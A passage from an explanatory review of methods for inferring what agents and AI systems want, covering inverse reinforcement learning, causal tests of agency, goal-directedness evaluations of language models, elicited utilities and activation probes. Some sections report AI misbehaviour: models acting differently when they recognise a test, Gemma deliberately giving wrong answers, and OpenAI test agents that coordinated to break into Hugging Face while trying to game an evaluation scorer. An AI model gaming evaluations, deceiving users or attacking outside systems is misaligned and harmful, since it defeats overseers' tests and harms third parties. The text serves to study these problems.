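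Skalse and Abate show that if we assume the Boltzmann planner, we can recover the agent's whole ranking of policies even if *β* is wrong, but not if the planner is wrong in any other way. If we only want to know which policies are best, it is enough that the best actions are always the most probable ones and that every action has some chance of occurring. With two actions, the agent must therefore err less than half of the time, as we required of the mouse. If we assume the optimal planner instead, it must be exactly right.

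Errors about the environment or the discount factor are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny one can lead to a very wrong reward. They also show that a small error in the observed policy can have this effect for any planner that responds smoothly to changes in the reward. For example, a mouse that goes to the cheese 50.1% of the time behaves almost identically to one that goes there 49.9% of the time, but under the Boltzmann planner we would infer opposite goals for them. They note that the proof for policy errors depends on nearly indifferent agents, and that we could exclude such agents by setting a minimum size for rewards.

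The method still infers a reward when the planner is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that this reward remains well defined but need not be the agent's own. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that the reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. For example, a driver who takes a slow road because they don't know about a faster one may appear to prefer the slow road.

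Many of these results also assume that the agent's policy stays the same while we collect data. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies one exception, an agent that is still learning how to get what it wants. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) considers another, an AI system that can recognise an evaluation and act differently during it. If the system behaves well only when it recognises a test, we may infer the wrong goal from the test results even with a correct planner.

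## Testing a goal attribution in new situations

If two goals would lead the mouse to make the same moves in every situation we have watched, watching those situations again won't show us which goal it has. We need a situation in which the two goals would lead to different moves. Suppose the mouse wants either the cheese or just to be near its smell. We could put the cheese in an airtight box that the mouse knows how to open, and place a cloth that smells of cheese at the other end of the corridor.

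A few trials of this kind are worth more than any number of ordinary ones. Suppose the mouse errs 20% of the time whichever goal it has. When the goals disagree, the true goal gives the mouse's move a probability of 0.8 on four trials out of five and 0.2 on the fifth, and the false goal does the reverse. On average, the true goal therefore saves

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits

per trial compared with the false one. Ten such trials save about 12 bits, which corresponds to odds of about 4,000 to one.

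If the mouse goes to the cloth, it may still want the cheese and mistake the cloth for it. We can check by repeating the trial. A mouse that wants cheese should give up on the cloth after finding none there a few times, but one that likes the smell has no reason to give up. So we always test a goal together with assumptions about what the system believes and how well it pursues the goal. No new situation can distinguish a mouse that wants the cheese from one that wants to avoid it and makes the opposite mistakes, because both would always behave the same way.

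### Would the system adapt?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this kind of test to define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size may block a pipe as well as a valve would, but it is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does qualify, since it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it.

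Their example is also a mouse, which stands on the middle one of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and one that chooses left gets it with probability 0.3. If we move the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, the two figures swap. They also swap if we make the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side 75% of the time. A mouse that wants cheese and has had enough trials to notice will switch to choosing left in both cases. One that just likes choosing right will carry on as before.

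Similar experiments can separate what a system wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose we deliver the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues generalise this by cutting off a variable's effects and checking whether the system still adapts to changes in that variable. MEG couldn't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants an end to hunger, but this test might. We could use cheese that doesn't reduce the mouse's hunger, let the mouse learn this, then move the cheese and see whether the mouse still follows it.

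Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds all the decisions and goals in a system under several assumptions. The agents must always respond optimally and break ties in a fixed way. The experimenters must be able to change how each variable depends on its causes in any way they like, and the agents must be able to learn of the change. Our mouse misses one time in five, so it violates the optimality assumption. That assumption also excludes a mouse that hates cheese but always picks the worst action for avoiding it. Such a mouse would adapt to every change just as a cheese lover does.

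Kenton and colleagues prefer their test to Orseau and colleagues' comparison of description lengths. They point out that a system with a single yes-or-no choice has a policy too short for any goal to compress. This is true, but our mouse's 100 moves don't have that problem. Kenton and colleagues also worry that a method based only on actual behaviour could attribute to the rock the goal of blocking the pipe. That seems less likely, because "it stays where it is" describes the rock more briefly than any goal does. But a more elaborate system could also be optimal for a goal by accident, and we might then need to change its situation to find out whether it has that goal.

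The thermostat is again a borderline case. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. It doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent on its own. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most trained AI systems the same way, because the training process adapts to its environment and the finished policy generally doesn't. Language models are harder to classify, because a model with fixed weights may still behave differently when its prompt describes a change in circumstances.

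The test needs experiments that we may be unable to run. In a comment on the forum post that summarises the work, also called *Discovering Agents*, a reader objects that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can alter it and we know it only through its effects. The reader adds that people can change their whole policy after a single event, which blurs the line between one choice and the rule behind it. These objections matter less for software, where we can often change the environment and run the system again.

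### Predicting behaviour in an environment nobody has tried

We sometimes have to predict what a system will do in a new environment before we can test it there. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far we can do this from the system's behaviour elsewhere. Their assumptions favour the observer, who knows what the system is trying to maximise and can see how well it does. The system acts as if it had a causal model of the world and always takes the best action according to that model. Its model is also correct about what each action leads to in the original environment, a condition they call grounding. Only the rest of the model is unknown to the observer.

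In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original environment, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment B makes all of these patients well, and A makes half of them well. Among the other 60%, each treatment makes a third well. Overall, B succeeds with 60% of patients and A with 40%, so the system chooses B.

Now suppose every patient also takes a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. B did better in patients with good blood pressure, but we know this only for the 40% whose blood pressure was good without the second drug. The other 60% may differ from them in ways that nobody recorded. If B would help none of the other 60% and A would help all of them, B succeeds with 40% of all patients and A with 80%. If the reverse is true, B succeeds with 100% and A with 20%. B's advantage therefore lies between −40 and +80 percentage points.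 The system may believe anything in this range, so we can't tell whether it will choose B again.

When the system has no further information about each patient, the main theorem implies that we can rule out A exactly when

*P*(good blood pressure and well, given B) + *P*(good blood pressure and ill, given A) > 1.

Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Whenever the condition fails, some model of the world fits all the observed behaviour and makes A at least as good as B. If the treatments worked equally well for patients with good blood pressure, and these patients made up a share *p* of the total, the sum would be 1.5*p*. We could then rule out A if *p* were greater than two thirds. Prediction is easier when the new environment resembles a common situation in the old one.

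Observing the system in several environments narrows the range. If we know that something about the patients' blood pressure has changed but not what, we can't rule out any choice, whatever the record contains. Small errors in the system's beliefs also widen the range. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the system's probabilities to differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 (in total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are), the range grew to between −55 and +88 points.

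Suppose a system has learned a goal of its own instead of the one we measure, and at least 90% of the patients who are healthy by our measure are also healthy by the system's. B's advantage by the system's standard can then be anywhere from −64 to +82 points. If we assume nothing about how the two goals are related, the range is from −100 to +100, and we learn nothing from the record about the next environment.

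These bounds are worst cases over every causal model that fits, including contrived ones. They don't include a complexity penalty, which would give contrived models less weight. They also show why a surprising action alone doesn't refute a goal attribution. If the system chose A in the new environment, it might still want patients to be well and believe that A was better for them.

### Unable or unwilling

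With a language model, experiments are cheap, because we can rewrite the situation and run the model again. But when a model fails to reach a goal, it may lack the ability, or it may not be pursuing that goal very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance the model is capable of − random performance).

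A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, even if those abilities are poor, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

In one of the tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower by choosing two blocks from a set of three, four or five. The simulated blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. To find out what a model is capable of, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower task with errors of that size. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model could average 17 cm according to the simulation, but its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

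The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the spring of 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have reached it. A common failing was taking too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. The same models measured more carefully when measuring was the whole task. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

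A model might also do worse on the whole task because combining several skills is itself a skill, which the separate tests don't measure. Everitt and colleagues report that low goal-directedness is not the same as the decline in performance that comes with longer texts, which rules out one version of this explanation. Their measure also takes the goal as given, so it can show how fully a model uses its skills to build towers, but not what other goals it may be pursuing.

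Arghal and colleagues looked for influences on behaviour other than the goal by changing the situation. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square in grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just following a habit such as going right.

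The useless key is a test of the kind that Kenton and colleagues describe. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door the key has no use, so the model would ignore it if it had pursued the key only to open the door, but would still collect it if the key were itself a goal. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, which lies between the two predictions. In another layout, two routes to the goal were equally short and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, against 76% in the same layout without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from texts about games that keys bring progress. That could be a weak goal or a habit, and either would produce much the same behaviour in grids.

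### Preferences in a model's answers

We can also ask models directly what they prefer. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, present a model with many pairs of outcomes and fit a utility to each outcome from its choices. The method assumes that the utility of an outcome *x* varies randomly around an average *μ*x, with a spread of *σ*x. If the variations are independent and follow a bell curve, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

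Φ((*μ*x − *μ*y) / √(*σ*x² + *σ*y²)),

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below *t*.

Unlike a tailor-made objective, utilities of this kind can't fit every possible set of answers. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies the method to 144 scenarios, with ten questions about each of the 10,296 possible pairs. Specifying one ranking of 144 scenarios takes about 830 bits, far fewer than the 10,296 needed to list a preference for every pair. With these numbers, the bound we used for the mouse's goals implies that if a model's preference in each pair were a coin toss, there would be at most a 5% chance that any ranking agreed with more than about 67% of the preferences. Closer agreement than that is good evidence of consistent preferences.

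Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities accounted for models' choices more accurately as the models got larger. They also compared the utility that a model's choices implied for a lottery with the average utility of the lottery's prizes, and found a smaller gap in larger models. This is a stronger test than the fit to the original choices, because a model can rank prizes consistently without valuing lotteries in this way.

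But a model could give consistent answers without pursuing the outcomes it says it prefers. It might have learned how a person with steady opinions would answer. The utilities would then predict its answers well but its actions poorly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that in a plain conversation a language model has no actions apart from what it says. We often catch people lying because they do one thing and say another, but conversation alone can't provide this evidence. The paper suggests that models which use tools or write software may be easier to interpret, since their actions could contradict their words.

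The same paper gives a more general reason why the intentions of language models are hard to establish. We can often infer a system's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. But with a language model, unlike with an animal, we are unsure of both its beliefs and desires, and many combinations of the two explain the same actions.

Changing the situation is a weaker test of a model's goals than we might hope, because a new prompt can also change what the model believes. In one of the paper's experiments, a prompt told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept to this identity under ordinary questioning, but it did not when a different prompt told it to pretend to be Qwen. The first prompt seems to have changed its beliefs, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped the roles in a well-known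 set of honesty tests when told that it could stop role-playing. To test whether a model would lie about a fact, an experimenter has to check that the model still believes the fact in the new context, and questioning a model that may be lying is not a reliable way to check.

In another example, a user asked Gemma, a smaller Google model, a multiple-choice question, said that the correct answer would help in building a weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, which looks like an attempt to deceive. But it frequently went on to explain that it was deliberately obstructing the user, which a deceiver has no reason to do. Gemma may have been trying to refuse while still obeying the single-letter instruction, or it may have been trying to deceive but could not leave out the explanation.

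In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticised research on scheming by AI systems for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In Gemma's case, a useful control would be to let the model refuse in words. If the wrong answers then disappeared, the single-letter instruction would explain them better than a wish to deceive would.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent had to submit a piece of data as proof that it had exploited a particular weakness. Many had accidentally received unsolvable tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with each other, and about 700 of these joined the attack. They might have been trying to steal the answers, or to learn how the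 automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the evidence. It included more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand the scorer.

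The best evidence for this is what the agents did once they could produce the answers. According to Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026), within four hours they had a method that worked for every task. An agent that only wanted answers had no reason to continue. But the agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. They spent days looking for ways around this check, and the attack grew out of that work. The two goals called for much the same behaviour only until the agents had the answers.

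As far as the investigators know, the check did not exist, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. So the motive makes sense only given the agents' false belief. Someone who assumed that the agents knew how the scorer worked would have found their behaviour pointless or looked for some other goal. An experiment could also distinguish the two motives. If we convincingly told similar agents that nobody would read their transcripts, those that only wanted to pass should submit their answers and stop.

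Wijk and colleagues are cautious about their conclusion. Their data missed a small part of the activity, and the transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. An overall motive may also not apply to every one of the 700 agents.

### Looking inside

The investigators could read the agents' reasoning, which is much more direct evidence of a motive than their actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* accepts that when a model's written reasoning states a plan to deceive, the correct label is generally clear. But a model's reasoning may leave out what actually influenced its answer, so we can't conclude that it had no plan just because it didn't write one down.

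Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. Arghal and colleagues decoded their rough map from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B using small networks called probes, which identified about 70% of the squares correctly. The probes often marked several squares around the true position of the model or the goal, but their best guess was on average less than two steps from that position, even in the largest grids.

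This gives us a way to separate mistaken beliefs from missing goals. Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves on the reconstructed map and compared them with the model's actual moves. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map. The model may have been making sensible attempts to reach the goal with mistaken beliefs about where things were. Some of the agreement could also be luck, since several moves are often equally good and a wrong move may happen to suit an inaccurate map. Overall, the map predicted the model's moves less well than the real grid did. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to one position for the model and one for the goal. More of the moves fitted when they allowed several candidate positions, but a looser standard always makes fitting easier.

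The probes also detected traces of plans. A probe could predict the model's next move 66% of the time from activations recorded just after the model finished reasoning, compared with 42% from activations recorded just before it started. The best probe predicted the first five moves correctly only 7% of the time, though random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time.

However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the activations with activations from a grid in which the model or the goal was elsewhere. If the model were using the information at that point, its moves should change. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had found the map, had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at the positions that held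 the grid or the position just before the model's answer. These experiments were preliminary, but they don't show that the model uses the map to choose its moves. Even if it does, having information about where the goal square is differs from having the goal of reaching it, because a model instructed to avoid the square would also need that information.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for signs of goal-directedness in general, without first naming a goal. They compare two ways of producing a policy. One is to pick a reward function at random and find a nearly optimal policy for it, and the other is to pick a policy at random. Their score is

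*P*(policy | random reward) / *P*(policy | random choice).

The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the number of bits that a code based on random rewards saves in describing the policy. Every policy is optimal for some reward, but some policies are optimal for many more rewards than others. For example, staying in one place is optimal only if nowhere within reach is worth the trip. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to tell how they had produced policies from 10,000 small random environments, and its most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in place.

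For language models, Xu and Rivera replaced rewards with training signals. They trained some copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an early open model from Meta, on a signal from every token in a set of maths problems, and others on a signal from one random token per text. They meant the second kind of training to resemble a rare reward, which a system can earn only by looking far ahead. A classifier that read the activations could distinguish the two kinds of copy, even when they had learned from a different set of problems, and it placed copies trained on ten tokens in between. Xu and Rivera call these results preliminary. The classifier evidently detects something about how a model was trained, but it detects goal-directedness only if rare training signals are a good analogue for distant rewards.

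Some goals may have no internal representation for a probe to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens an attack by another. An opponent can use this pattern to predict the program's moves, yet the program may contain nothing that represents a discovered attack, because it finds each one separately by searching through possible continuations. So if a goal predicts a system's behaviour well in new situations, failing to find that goal inside the system is weak evidence against it.
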